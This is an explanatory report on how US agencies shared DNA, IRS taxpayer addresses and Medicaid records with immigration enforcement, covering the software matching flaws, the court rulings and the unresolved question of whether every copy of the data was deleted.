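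Many of these samples may have been lawful, because officers can take DNA from a citizen they arrest for a federal crime. The clearest problem is that CBP labeled more than 525 citizens "detainee", a category the 2005 Act limits to noncitizens. At least 40 of them were minors. Some entries could list the wrong citizenship or label, but CBP would then have been sending DNA to the FBI based on unreliable records.

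CBP listed no suspected offense for about 40 citizens. One was a 25-year-old whom officers swabbed at Chicago's Midway airport in 2021 and released without presenting a case to prosecutors. Altogether, about 865 citizens never faced formal federal charges, so no judge reviewed the evidence against them. That doesn't prove their arrests were unlawful.

The DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, told Congress in July 2025 that his office had just finished writing a report related to the collection of children's DNA. When the Georgetown researchers requested it, the office produced two unrelated documents and did not identify any such report or draft.

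### Family tests and the 2025 biometrics proposal

A family test compares an adult's DNA with a child's to check whether they are related. Rapid DNA machines can do this in about 90 minutes without a conventional laboratory, and DHS began using them at the southern border in 2019. A child inherits one copy of each locus from each parent, so a parent should share at least one repeat count with the child at every locus. If the child has 12 and 15 repeats at one locus, an adult with 15 and 17 could be the parent. An adult with 9 and 17 probably isn't the parent, although a rare mutation can cause a single mismatch.

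These tests can expose an adult who falsely claims a child, but a stepparent or adoptive parent would also fail. They can be done without creating a permanent criminal record. DHS has blurred the distinction between testing families and creating such records at its family detention center in Dilley, Texas. Members of Congress who visited in May 2026 said officials gave conflicting reasons for taking families' DNA. DHS later confirmed that ICE may take DNA from children there aged 14 and older and that the samples go to CODIS. ICE said it knew of no assessment of the practice's effects on privacy or civil rights.

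On November 3, 2025, DHS published a proposed rule, *Collection and Use of Biometrics by U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services*, that would expand DNA testing in applications for visas, asylum and other benefits. It would let USCIS require biometrics from anyone of any age associated with an application, and would expand biometric collection when officers arrest noncitizens. USCIS could request DNA to prove a family relationship or, where relevant to a benefit, biological sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Plan Requires Biometrics From All Immigration Benefit Seekers*.

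USCIS says it would destroy the raw DNA after testing, which would protect people better than the FBI's practice of keeping the swab. But Biometric Update reports that USCIS would keep the test results and a partial profile in the person's immigration file, and could share them with law enforcement where the law allows. KIND (2025), a legal aid group for migrant children, objects that the proposed rule would cover infants and toddlers and that DHS ignored alternatives designed for children. Public comments closed in January 2026. DHS does not appear to have issued a final rule, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project still lists the rule as a proposal.

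### How often a sample matches a crime

The government argues that DNA from detainees helps solve crimes, and its records include matches to homicides and sexual offenses. This argument has mostly led to criticism that DHS collects too little DNA. In 2021 the inspector general found that CBP and other DHS agencies had failed to take DNA from some people arrested for crimes. GAO reported that CBP sampled only 37% of the nearly 1.7 million people it encountered in fiscal 2022. Some of the rest were exempt and others were missed because officers had run out of kits, but CBP had not recorded the reasons systematically. It later did so, as GAO had recommended.

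Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, cited a whistleblower's figures indicating that CBP sent about 843,000 DNA samples after 2.3 million encounters from October 2022 to June 2023. He said the shortfall let criminals cross the border, according to The Washington Times (2024).

But according to GAO, the FBI confirmed only 227 matches among the 970,420 samples that CBP collected from fiscal 2020 through 2022, or about one for every 4,300. More matches may have followed as the FBI processed its backlog and police collected new evidence.

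ICE's early match rate was much higher than CBP's. A May 2021 training presentation listed 69 matches from about six months of samples, including one to a stolen Ford Pinto. ICE had collected 16,392 samples since the previous October, so the rate was roughly one match per 240 samples. It was probably higher because ICE mostly arrested people who had been living in the United States, while many of the people CBP sampled had just arrived and had little chance to leave DNA at an American crime scene. The 2021 rate probably doesn't apply to ICE's current detainees, because the largest group of them has no criminal history.

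A match also doesn't mean police solved a crime. The CBP and ICE counts don't show how many matches led to a conviction, how many cases police would have solved anyway, or how many of the matched people were in civil custody.

Collecting more samples can delay investigations. FBI Director Christopher Wray told Congress in 2023 that noncitizens' DNA had caused "massive budget and personnel shortfalls" and that 650,000 samples were waiting to be processed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The backlog had nearly tripled by the end of the following fiscal year. Unless the laboratory processes urgent samples first, a sample from someone who has just crossed the border can delay one from a person arrested for rape.

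### Civil detainees, their relatives and the Fourth Amendment

In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that police may take DNA when they arrest someone with probable cause for a serious offense. The majority called this "a legitimate police booking procedure" like fingerprinting, according to NACDL's *Supreme Court Rules DNA Collection on Arrest Constitutional, Under Certain Circumstances* (2013). The Justice Department used the same comparison to defend its 2020 rule.

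The comparison is weaker for immigration detainees. Wyden wrote that about 97% of the noncitizens in CBP's data were in civil custody, so most had no serious charge for a judge to review. The Maryland law also barred the state from processing a sample before the person's first court appearance, while DHS can send a sample to the FBI without any hearing.

Critics also say identification isn't the program's real aim. In March 2025 an ICE lawyer wrote that the "primary purpose" of the collection authority was to build a national database for solving crimes. This was one lawyer's reading, in reply to a question about family tests, and DHS has not said whether it agrees. The delay in getting results also supports the critics' view, since fingerprints identify most detainees long before their DNA profiles are ready. But delay alone may not persuade a court, since the dissenting justices in *King*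 raised it and were outvoted.

The government has a stronger argument for taking DNA from people at the border, where courts allow more searches without suspicion, than from people ICE arrests in Chicago. *King* didn't decide either question. If courts accept that a civil arrest is enough to justify taking DNA, the profile of a person who overstayed a visa will be included for life in the same searches as a convicted burglar's.

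Collecting a detainee's DNA can also make relatives easier to find. Brothers usually share more DNA than strangers do, so a crime-scene sample from one may partly match the other's profile. The FBI expanded profiles from 13 loci to 20 in 2017, partly to improve this kind of analysis. According to the Briggs complaint, CODIS allows searches that return partial matches, which can point to a close relative. That relative may be a US citizen whose DNA officers have never had reason to collect. Partial matches can help solve serious crimes, but they can also lead police to question innocent relatives.

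Removing a profile is difficult. An arrestee must send the FBI a certified court order showing that the charge ended in dismissal or acquittal, or that prosecutors filed no charge within the time allowed. Someone arrested for impeding a federal officer but never charged may have to wait five years. The process suits civil detainees even less, because they have no criminal charge for a court to dismiss. The process also covers only the profile, and according to the complaint, the law doesn't require the FBI to destroy the swab.

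Briggs and the other three plaintiffs are US citizens whom federal agents arrested during protests at ICE's detention center in Broadview, Illinois. Prosecutors never charged two of them, and the charges against the other two were dismissed. The plaintiffs want the government to destroy their samples and delete their profiles. DHS says federal law requires it to take DNA from people arrested for federal crimes. On October 5, 2026, the government asked the court to dismiss the case, and its final brief on that request was due on December 4, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Briggs v. Mullin* (2026).

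George Retes, an Army veteran, is separately challenging the DNA swab agents took after detaining him in a raid on the California cannabis farm where he worked as a guard. Even if these plaintiffs win, a court could limit its ruling to unlawful arrests or minor offenses. Such a ruling would not settle the law for civil immigration detainees, who supply most of the profiles.

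## Tax addresses given to ICE: an audit and two appeals rulings

A tax return usually includes the filer's home address. Immigrants who can't get a Social Security number can register with the IRS for an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, but they must provide their full name and address, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explained in an early ruling on whether ICE may have those addresses. In August 2025 the IRS sent ICE 47,289 address records. An audit and several lawsuits have since revealed how the IRS selected them, in more detail than is public for most transfers of this kind.

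### What section 6103 requires

Congress adopted the confidentiality rule in Section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after Watergate. The rule protects both tax returns and "return information." It has exceptions for purposes such as responding to terrorism or investigating crime, but the IRS has said that none of them covers immigration enforcement. Federal employees who willfully disclose protected information face civil and criminal penalties.

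ICE relied on subsection (i)(2), an exception for investigating and prosecuting federal crimes other than tax crimes. It doesn't require a court order, unlike the exceptions for obtaining what taxpayers reported about themselves or for locating fugitives. It generally covers only information that the IRS got from somebody else, such as an employer's report of wages. But Congress added a clause in 1978 stating that a taxpayer's identity, which includes the mailing address, does not count as taxpayer-supplied information for this purpose, even though the address on a return comes from the taxpayer.

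A request under (i)(2) must meet several conditions:

- It must come in writing from the head of a federal agency, an inspector general or one of certain Justice Department officials.
- It must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax periods involved, the legal authority for the investigation and the specific reasons the information may be relevant.
- The IRS may give the information only to employees who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or a related proceeding, and they may use it solely for that work.

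The last condition matters because deportation is a civil process. If ICE gets an address for a criminal case, it can't lawfully use that address just to make a civil immigration arrest.

ICE must supply a person's address to get that person's address from the IRS. Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, the first of the two appeals rulings, explained that an agency may want to confirm the address it has or find out whether the person has moved. The IRS had long rejected requests for only an address. Its staff manual still listed them as "invalid" in 2025, although the IRS had acknowledged in some internal memos that the law could be read either way.

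### The agreement and the August 2025 transfer

On April 7, 2025, less than three weeks after Executive Order 14243 directed agencies to share more data, the secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security signed an agreement on ICE's requests for taxpayer addresses. The agreement cites the crime of failing to leave the country after a final order of removal, which gives ICE the criminal investigation that (i)(2) requires. For each person, ICE agreed to supply a name and address, the date and case number of the removal order, and the names of the officers personally working on the case. The IRS agreed to review every request and return any that did not meet the requirements.

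Immigrant groups had already sued after news reports that a deal was coming, but on May 12 a trial judge refused to block it. On June 27, ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS sent 47,289 records on August 7, about 3.7% of the number requested.

ICE listed the same employee as the point of contact for all 1.28 million requests, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus' *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026). At one minute per request, that employee would have needed more than ten years of full-time work. ICE may have had other officers ready to investigate the cases, but the IRS had no way to identify them from the requests.

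### How the IRS matched the records

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, examined the transfer in *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026). Because ICE had asked about so many people, the IRS wrote software to check the requests and find the matching taxpayers.

The software first checked whether ICE had supplied an address. It treated any five- or nine-digit number as a ZIP code and accepted the entry. "12345 Main Street" passed without a ZIP code because the street number has five digits. Nonexistent codes such as 99999 and 00000 also passed. Entries stating that the person had refused to provide an address passed too if they were followed by filler digits. TIGTA invented the addresses in its examples but copied the format of real entries.

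If ICE had supplied a taxpayer number, such as a Social Security number, the software then compared the name and number with IRS records. If both matched, it released the person's last known address without checking the address ICE had supplied. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that this method produced 42,695 of the records, or 90.3%.

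If ICE had no taxpayer number, the software required an exact match on both name and address. "AVENUE" did not match "AVE", and even a period after "AVE" prevented a match. This method presumably produced the other 4,594 records.

Suppose ICE asks the IRS about two people. For Ana Ruiz, ICE gives a correct taxpayer number, but the address field contains only "FAILED TO PROVIDE, TX, 000010000". The nine digits pass the first test, the name and number match, and the IRS sends ICE her home address. It shouldn't have, because ICE's request did not include an address for her. For Luis Mora, ICE gives no taxpayer number, but it does give his correct address, 250 Oak Avenue, with a real ZIP code. The IRS has "250 Oak Ave" on file, so the software reports no match.

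The rules were loose enough to let through the request for Ruiz but too strict to find Mora, and these problems needed separate fixes. Checking ZIP codes against a list of real ones would have stopped many requests like the one for Ruiz. Converting addresses to a standard format, as mailing software does, would have found Mora. But to check that the address ICE supplied belonged to the taxpayer, the IRS also needed to compare it with the addresses on that person's current and past returns.

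Names also caused missed matches. For example, "JOHN MICHAEL DOE" failed to match "JOHNMICHAEL DOE" even when ICE had supplied a taxpayer number. People with two surnames, which are common in Latin America, may have been especially likely to go unmatched. TIGTA looked for examples of each problem but did not count every case. The 3.7% match rate therefore doesn't show what share of the people ICE was looking for file tax returns, or how many more addresses the IRS would have released with better software.

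It is also unclear whether the IRS sent ICE any addresses for the wrong people. TaxProf Blog (2026) calls misidentification a clear risk of answering incomplete requests. For most records the risk is probably smaller than the bad addresses suggest, since two people rarely share both a name and a taxpayer number. But if ICE had attached a different Maria Garcia's taxpayer number to a deportation case, the IRS software would have found a perfect match and returned that other woman's address. Comparing addresses might have exposed the mistake. TIGTA could not check for such errors because it could not trace ICE's data to its sources.

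### Security problems and an audit without recommendations

Agencies that receive tax data must meet IRS security standards. The IRS reviewed ICE's safeguards in November 2023 because ICE was already getting some tax information through the Justice Department. Findings from that review were still unresolved when the IRS sent the addresses in August 2025. The public version of TIGTA's report withholds their number and subjects, but TIGTA concluded that several could have affected how well ICE protected the new data.

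ICE was supposed to report every six months on how it was fixing the problems. It missed three reports in a row, the last due in January 2025, so the two departments signed their agreement without a plan from ICE. ICE submitted a plan that July but gave no date for completing the work. It also said it told its staff to view tax information at a federal prosecutor's office or work with an IRS criminal investigator, rather than receive the information directly. That instruction is hard to reconcile with ICE's request for 1.28 million addresses weeks earlier.

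In October 2025, TIGTA sent the IRS an email alert recommending that it follow up with ICE immediately. The IRS answered that the next plan was due in January 2026 and that it would review ICE's security again in April. As of May 2026, ICE had not submitted the January plan, and a partial government shutdown had postponed the April visit.

TIGTA's final report made no recommendations. It cited the pending lawsuits and the IRS's statement that it had shared nothing more with ICE under the agreement as reasons for making none about the faulty matching. TIGTA was already conducting a wider audit of the safeguards for shared tax data, and it planned to pass its security concerns to the DHS inspector general. It was reasonable to avoid duplicate work, but the IRS was left with no formal instruction to repair its software before using it again. TIGTA also did not assess whether the agreement was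 legal, so the lack of recommendations does not mean it found the transfer lawful.

### The February 2026 ruling on the agreement

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled on the agreement itself on February 24, 2026. The immigrant groups argued that the IRS could share an address only alongside other information, and that using tax records just to locate people required a court order. Judge Edwards, writing for a three-judge panel, found neither limit in the text of (i)(2).

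The groups had some evidence that Congress intended a narrower rule. A 1982 conference report stated that taxpayers' identities should keep their stronger protection unless an agency also asked for other information. The government cited a 1981 Senate report that supported the opposite reading. Edwards called the legislative history "murky at best" and held that it could not override clear text in any case. The IRS's old position did not help the groups much either, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

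The panel also held that the agreement was probably not a "final agency action", the kind the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. The agreement mostly repeated the conditions in (i)(2), so in the panel's view it created no new duties. The panel therefore upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction.

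But the panel stressed that ICE had to supply an address it knew to be the taxpayer's, and that "not any random address will suffice". At a hearing in October 2025, the government's lawyers had assured the judges that the IRS would not answer a request without a name and address, but the IRS had already answered such a request two months earlier.

The government corrected the record on February 11, 2026, with a declaration from Dottie Romo, the IRS's chief risk and control officer. Romo acknowledged that some addresses ICE supplied were incomplete and said the IRS had learned of the problem in late January. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who was hearing a separate case on the transfer, asked why the IRS had taken until February 11 to tell the court. She said the delay could show "bad faith".

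TIGTA's report, published four months later, suggests the delay was longer than it first appeared, because TIGTA had raised its concerns about address matching with IRS officials in November and December 2025. The IRS then reviewed the records by hand, which may explain some of the delay, but it could have told the judges in December that there might be a problem.

The February panel did not decide whether the transfer was lawful, because the groups had challenged only the agreement as written. Edwards wrote that the court expected the IRS to honor its lawyers' assurances from then on.

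### The September 2026 ruling on the transfer

The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit, had brought the case before Kollar-Kotelly with unions and a small-business group, challenging what the IRS had actually done. On November 21, in *CTR v IRS Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Kollar-Kotelly barred the IRS from sending ICE more tax information under (i)(2) except in strict compliance with that provision's conditions. She read "personally and directly engaged" to exclude an employee who merely passes information to others. The government had argued that an officer could meet this test even if the investigation began with "a high-level view of agency data".

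On appeal, the government argued that the Center for Taxpayer Rights had no right to sue because it had not shown that the agreement directly affected its core activities, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026). The government also denied that the transfer was a final agency action or would cause irreparable harm.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the IRS had not complied with the law but called this an error, not a policy. Judge Patricia Millett replied that Romo's declaration "essentially described" the data exchange program, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* (2026). Millett had the better argument, because the IRS wrote these rules into software and applied them to 1.28 million requests.

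On September 8, 2026, a second D.C. Circuit panel unanimously upheld the injunction, holding that the matching procedure was a final agency action because it departed from the terms of the agreement. The panel found the procedure likely unlawful for at least two reasons: ICE did not have to supply any address for the taxpayer, and nothing limited the disclosures to people personally and directly engaged in a criminal case. According to Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026), the panel wrote that "any random five or nine digits" could trigger a disclosure.

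Judge Cornelia Pillard, who wrote the opinion, also objected that the IRS had automated the checking of so many records "without any individual review", according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026). When the government complained that the injunction hindered law enforcement, Pillard answered that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

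The injunction also requires the IRS to notify the trial court before it makes further disclosures. The government called the injunction highly unusual and harmful, but the panel dismissed this argument as "weak sauce" because the IRS can file its notices under seal, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). The panel warned that the IRS was "on notice twice over" about the legal defects in its 2025 disclosures. The penalties apply to willful disclosures, and an official who repeats the practice after two warnings would have trouble calling it a mistake.

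### Why both rulings can stand

The first panel reviewed a written agreement that closely followed the statute, while the second reviewed software that departed from both the agreement and the statute. Millett sat on both panels, and both agreed that ICE may obtain an address for a criminal investigation if its request meets every condition in (i)(2).

The September ruling therefore doesn't end the sharing of tax addresses with ICE. If ICE sent a complete request for a person's address and named an officer working on that person's case, the IRS would have to answer it. The ruling probably prevents sharing on the scale of June 2025, because ICE would need far more officers to investigate a million people individually. The government's best legal argument, that Congress chose to make addresses available for criminal cases, succeeded in February and still stands after the September ruling, but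 it doesn't support requests that lack an address.

Both rulings are preliminary. Each panel decided only which side was likely to win, and Kollar-Kotelly still has to reach a final judgment on the transfer. Congress could also change (i)(2), either to allow bulk requests or to forbid requests for an address alone.

### Under 5% or more than 90%

The IRS estimated that less than 5% of the 47,289 disclosures, or at most about 2,360, involved incomplete or insufficient addresses from ICE. Two weeks after Romo's declaration, Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026). Her figure is about 18 times the IRS's upper estimate, but the two measure different things.

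The IRS counted visibly defective entries, such as "Unknown Address" or an address with no street name. Kollar-Kotelly counted every record that the IRS matched by taxpayer number, because the agency had released all of them without confirming that ICE had supplied an address belonging to the taxpayer. According to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*, she gave the example that a request with the address "Don't Care 12345" would have passed.

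If all the visibly defective entries were among the records matched by number, at least 40,000 other records in that group had entries that looked like addresses. Many of those addresses may have been correct, so the judge's count doesn't show that ICE supplied 42,695 bad addresses or that the IRS exposed 42,695 wrong people. The IRS's estimate also doesn't show that the other 95% of disclosures were lawful, because an address with a street, a city and a real ZIP code can still belong to somebody else.

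The number of unlawful disclosures depends on what (i)(2) requires of the IRS. The government could argue that a request is valid if it contains the taxpayer's address, whether or not the IRS checks it. The number of violations could then be much lower than 42,695, but finding it would require checking the records. In Kollar-Kotelly's view, the IRS must confirm the address before it discloses anything. Her reading fits the statute better, because the IRS may disclose information only in response to a valid request and can't know that a request is valid without checking the address.

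Her count could also be too low, because it covers only violations of the address requirement. One ICE employee received all the records. If that employee was not personally and directly engaged in the criminal cases, the IRS violated (i)(2) in all 47,289 disclosures, including those where the address ICE supplied was correct. The September panel found the procedure likely unlawful on this ground too.

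### The addresses ICE already has

The injunction that the D.C. Circuit upheld applies to the IRS, since neither ICE nor DHS is a defendant in that case. It can stop new transfers, but it doesn't govern what ICE does with the records it received in August 2025. On February 5, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred ICE and DHS from viewing, copying, using or otherwise acting on those records.

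According to TaxProf Blog, ICE has told the courts that it has not used the data to deport anyone and that the records are stored on a single government computer. The IRS told TIGTA that DHS and ICE had agreed not to look at or act on the data until the lawsuits end. No outside auditor appears to have confirmed either statement. Deleting the records would be fairly simple if they have stayed on one computer, but if ICE copied the addresses into a tool such as ELITE, officers might not be able to tell which ones came from the IRS.

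The government has appealed the Massachusetts order to the First Circuit, which heard arguments on October 7, 2026. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the judges repeatedly suggested the government's reading of the criminal exception could let it target nearly anyone's private returns. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it lifts the order, ICE's promise may be all that keeps officers from using the addresses.

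The government also does not appear to have asked the Supreme Court to review the D.C. Circuit's September ruling. It has until December 7, 2026, to do so, unless it gets an extension or has asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

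## Health and Social Security records: what court discovery revealed

Medicaid records cover more than 78 million people and have weaker legal protection than tax returns. In 2026 a lawsuit by 22 states led the government to admit that ICE had received Medicaid data on people protected by a court order, and that ICE could not be sure it had found every copy. The evidence came from sworn statements and from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions.

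### What Medicaid data contain

States run Medicaid and the federal government pays much of the cost, so states have to report to CMS on whom they cover. California's *Statement from the Department of Health Care Services* lists what the state sends every month for each member: name, address, date of birth, immigration status, and a Social Security or Medicaid number. CMS keeps these reports in the Transformed Medicaid Statistical Information System (T-MSIS), together with claims that show people's diagnoses and treatment.

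People without legal status can't enroll in regular Medicaid, but some are in T-MSIS because of Emergency Medicaid. Emergency Medicaid pays hospitals for emergency treatment of patients who would qualify for regular Medicaid if not for their immigration status. KFF Health News reports that hospital staff typically help these patients apply before they leave. It calls Emergency Medicaid enrollment the most obvious place for deportation officials to look.

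The difficulty is that T-MSIS doesn't record who lacks legal status. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), by a health policy research organization, examined the version of the database that researchers can use. It has four immigration categories:

- US citizens and nationals.
- "Qualified" noncitizens, such as green card holders.
- Lawfully present children and pregnant people whom some states cover early.
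- People eligible only for emergency services.

The emergency category includes people without legal status, but also green card holders still in a five-year waiting period and people on temporary visas. If 1,000 people in a county were in this category and 300 of them were in the country lawfully, CMS could not tell from the immigration field which 300. The researchers' version of the data is almost two years old, so some of the other 700 may have gained legal status since the state entered their data. CMS probably has newer data and may have more detail.

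The overlap was due to grow in October 2026, when a 2025 law would begin to exclude refugees, asylees and some other lawful immigrants from regular Medicaid. Those who needed emergency care would then be in the same category as people without legal status.

### The 2013 policy and the 2025 agreement

In October 2013, as new health insurance marketplaces opened under the Affordable Care Act, ICE published a policy against using health coverage data for immigration enforcement. CMS made a similar promise on its website, telling applicants that it would not use their immigration status for enforcement. States and hospitals repeated these assurances to patients. Neither promise was a law, and a judge later doubted that CMS could have kept its promise if DHS had insisted on the data.

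CMS broke with the policy in June 2025, when it sent data on enrollees in California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, D.C., to DHS. Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, cites the Associated Press's finding that CMS officials had tried to stop the transfer. Two advisers to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. overruled them and gave them 54 minutes to comply.

The two agencies then signed an agreement dated July 9, 2025. *ICE Is Getting Unprecedented Access to Medicaid Data*, by Feiger, Kelly and colleagues, describes its terms. Selected ICE employees would complete CMS's security training, receive CMS login credentials and search T-MSIS directly. Access lasted two months and could be renewed. ICE could keep what it found for as long as it thought necessary and could share it with others if it named them in writing. FlowingData's *ICE to access private data from Medicaid records* quotes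 the Associated Press as reporting that ICE could not download the data and could search it only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.

The agreement is inconsistent about which data ICE would get. One passage mentions bank account numbers, email addresses and IP addresses (which identify an internet connection). The formal description of the data omits all three and lists names, addresses, Social Security numbers, birth dates, telephone numbers, sex, race and ethnicity. Neither passage limits the searches to noncitizens.

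DHS and the health department publicly defended the sharing as a way to keep ineligible immigrants off Medicaid. But the purpose stated in the agreement is to give ICE "identity and location information on aliens identified by ICE", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The agreement also states that it is not a matching agreement, so the two agencies did not follow the Privacy Act's procedures for computer matching. It cites as legal authority a 2019 routine use that lets CMS assist other agencies. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that this routine use covers only help with running health benefit programs. That seems right, but the court that later allowed some of the sharing relied on other laws.

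### From a full block to a limited permission

Twenty states sued in July 2025. On August 12, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that CMS appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access" to information about every Medicaid patient in the country, including citizens. He did not consider it categorically unlawful for DHS to get health agency data for immigration enforcement. But the agencies had dropped a policy that patients and states relied on, and they had not weighed the harm to Medicaid or considered a narrower exchange, such as sharing only addresses. He found that this was probably "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. He therefore barred CMS from sharing the suing states' data for immigration enforcement, and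 DHS from using it for that purpose, until the agencies completed a proper decision process. Kentucky's governor and Wisconsin joined the case soon afterwards, bringing the number of states to 22.

The government can easily overcome an injunction based on a missing explanation by having the agency write the explanation. By late November 2025, ICE had rescinded its 2013 policy in a memo that gave reasons, and CMS had published a notice of its plans. ICE argued that reliance on the old promise by people in the country unlawfully deserved "little to no weight", since the law generally already requires them to give DHS their addresses.

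The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (December 29, 2025) reached a very different result from the August order of the same title. Chhabria called the new documents "hardly masterpieces" but found them good enough to justify sharing basic information. He relied mainly on the 1952 provision that requires agencies to share noncitizens' identity and location on request.

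The tax code has no exception for that provision, but the confidentiality section of the Social Security Act, which covers the health department's records, has an exception for disclosures that other federal laws provide for. The states argued that CMS also had to issue its own regulation before using the exception. Chhabria answered that this would let CMS defeat a command from Congress just by declining to write the regulation.

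Under the order, CMS may share data from the 22 states only if it comes from Medicaid, concerns only noncitizens "who are not lawfully residing in the United States", and is limited to citizenship and immigration status, address, telephone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. If CMS can't separate this information from protected records, such as those of citizens and green card holders, it must not share any of it.

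Chhabria blocked everything beyond those fields because the government could not explain what else it wanted. At a December hearing, its lawyers said ICE's policy covered only people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but in their next brief they wrote that it did not rule out data on citizens. The wording seemed to allow even medical records.

If CMS's database has the same categories as the one KFF examined, every noncitizen category includes people who are in the country lawfully. Under the rule on inseparable data, CMS then couldn't lawfully pick people out by their T-MSIS immigration code. It would need another source, such as a list from ICE of people with final removal orders.

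### The January 2026 transfers

The August injunction expired on January 5, 2026. Two days later, CMS sent ICE a file with data on millions of people, including people in the country legally. Another file covered refugees in Minnesota and included US citizens. Refugees also have legal status, so the whole file appears to have been outside the order, although the citizens' data drew the most attention.

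The states didn't know this at first. They had asked the government to confirm a notice telling patients that ICE would not get data on anyone lawfully present. The State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes the replies. On February 6, government lawyers wrote that they believed they were complying, but that having a green card or visa did not settle whether someone was legally present, because "even a green card holder could be removed". On February 20, they wrote that ICE was still working out how a "large and complex data set" fitted the terms of the injunction. They also said that ICE had not loaded the data into any system its officers used, and that they had asked ICE to keep the data quarantined.

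In its first answer, the government confuses whether someone has legal status with whether they could lose it. A green card holder who commits a serious crime may face deportation but normally remains a lawful resident until the case ends.

In March the government proposed to filter the file and load only the records of people with final removal orders. This would have excluded most lawful residents, though probably not all. An immigration judge who grants "withholding of removal", which protects people likely to face persecution in a particular country, also issues a removal order, but the person can stay and work in the United States. The states counted these people as lawfully present. ICE's filter would have excluded people whose removal orders a court had put on hold, but apparently not people granted withholding.

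Shortly before the states filed their motion on March 26, the government offered to delete the data. It also said that CMS had sent information on "individuals shown in the T-MSIS database as non-citizens". CMS seems to have selected people by the database's own categories, which KFF had warned in January could not isolate people without legal status. The government's lawyers had written in February that ICE based its requests on removal cases it was pursuing. Both statements can be true if CMS sent far more data than ICE had requested.

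At a hearing on April 30, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data, according to *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026). Chhabria warned that if the government couldn't be "sufficiently careful", it couldn't use the information. In late May he ordered a pause. Until the court clarified the scope of the December injunction, CMS could not share any of the suing states' data with DHS, and DHS could not use the data it already had for immigration enforcement, according to *Administration Update* (Kozminski, 2026).

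### The second transfer and the copies

In July the Justice Department told the court that CMS had sent ICE the same file of millions of names again. The government said this happened by mistake while CMS was sharing data from states outside the lawsuit, according to LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), an NPR report. Although ICE's copy had been deleted, CMS had evidently kept the file in a form that staff could send.

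Alberto Briseno, a section chief at ICE's Homeland Security Investigations, declared that ICE had deleted the new copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later ICE searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the file from January 7. Briseno knew of no others, but wrote that the searches had "highlighted technological difficulties" in stating that ICE had found "every possible variation of the file". ICE promised to delete any more copies it found.

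The states then revealed in a July 16 motion that ICE had also sent the data to Palantir, which supplies the ELITE app. When they asked how the government had made sure that Palantir and other contractors no longer had the data, it answered that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the data had been deleted from the chat. In discovery, the government produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file.

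Palantir told NPR that the dataset "was purged pursuant to government instruction" and that its employees handle a customer's data only to help integrate and analyze it, and don't store it for Palantir's own purposes. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the only public evidence is a request to delete the data and the company's word that it complied. Removing a file from a chat also doesn't delete any copies that people have already downloaded.

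### Why ICE couldn't promise that every copy was gone

Briseno's caution was probably justified, because files in an ordinary office are easily copied and the copies are hard to find. Suppose an analyst opens a file called "CMS_Jan7" as a spreadsheet, keeps only the rows for Minnesota and saves them as "MN leads". A search for the original file's name will miss the new file, and so will a search for the original's hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, because changing even one character produces a different code. ICE would have to search inside its files for the names or Medicaid numbers, and even then it would miss encrypted files, files on disconnected laptops and copies held by contractors.

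As with the tax addresses, the problem gets worse if someone loads the records into a larger system that doesn't label each one with its source. ICE said in March that it had not loaded any of the data into its enforcement databases. If that remained true, it is the main reason, ahead of the deletions, to think the damage was limited.

A court can order an agency to delete data, but it can only enforce the order against copies it knows about. Chhabria's separate ban on using the data covers copies that nobody has found, but it is also hard to enforce, because an officer who goes to a house seldom has to tell a court where the address came from. In the tax case, ICE told the courts that it kept the IRS records on a single computer, which is much easier to check than a claim to have deleted every copy of a file that staff shared by chat.

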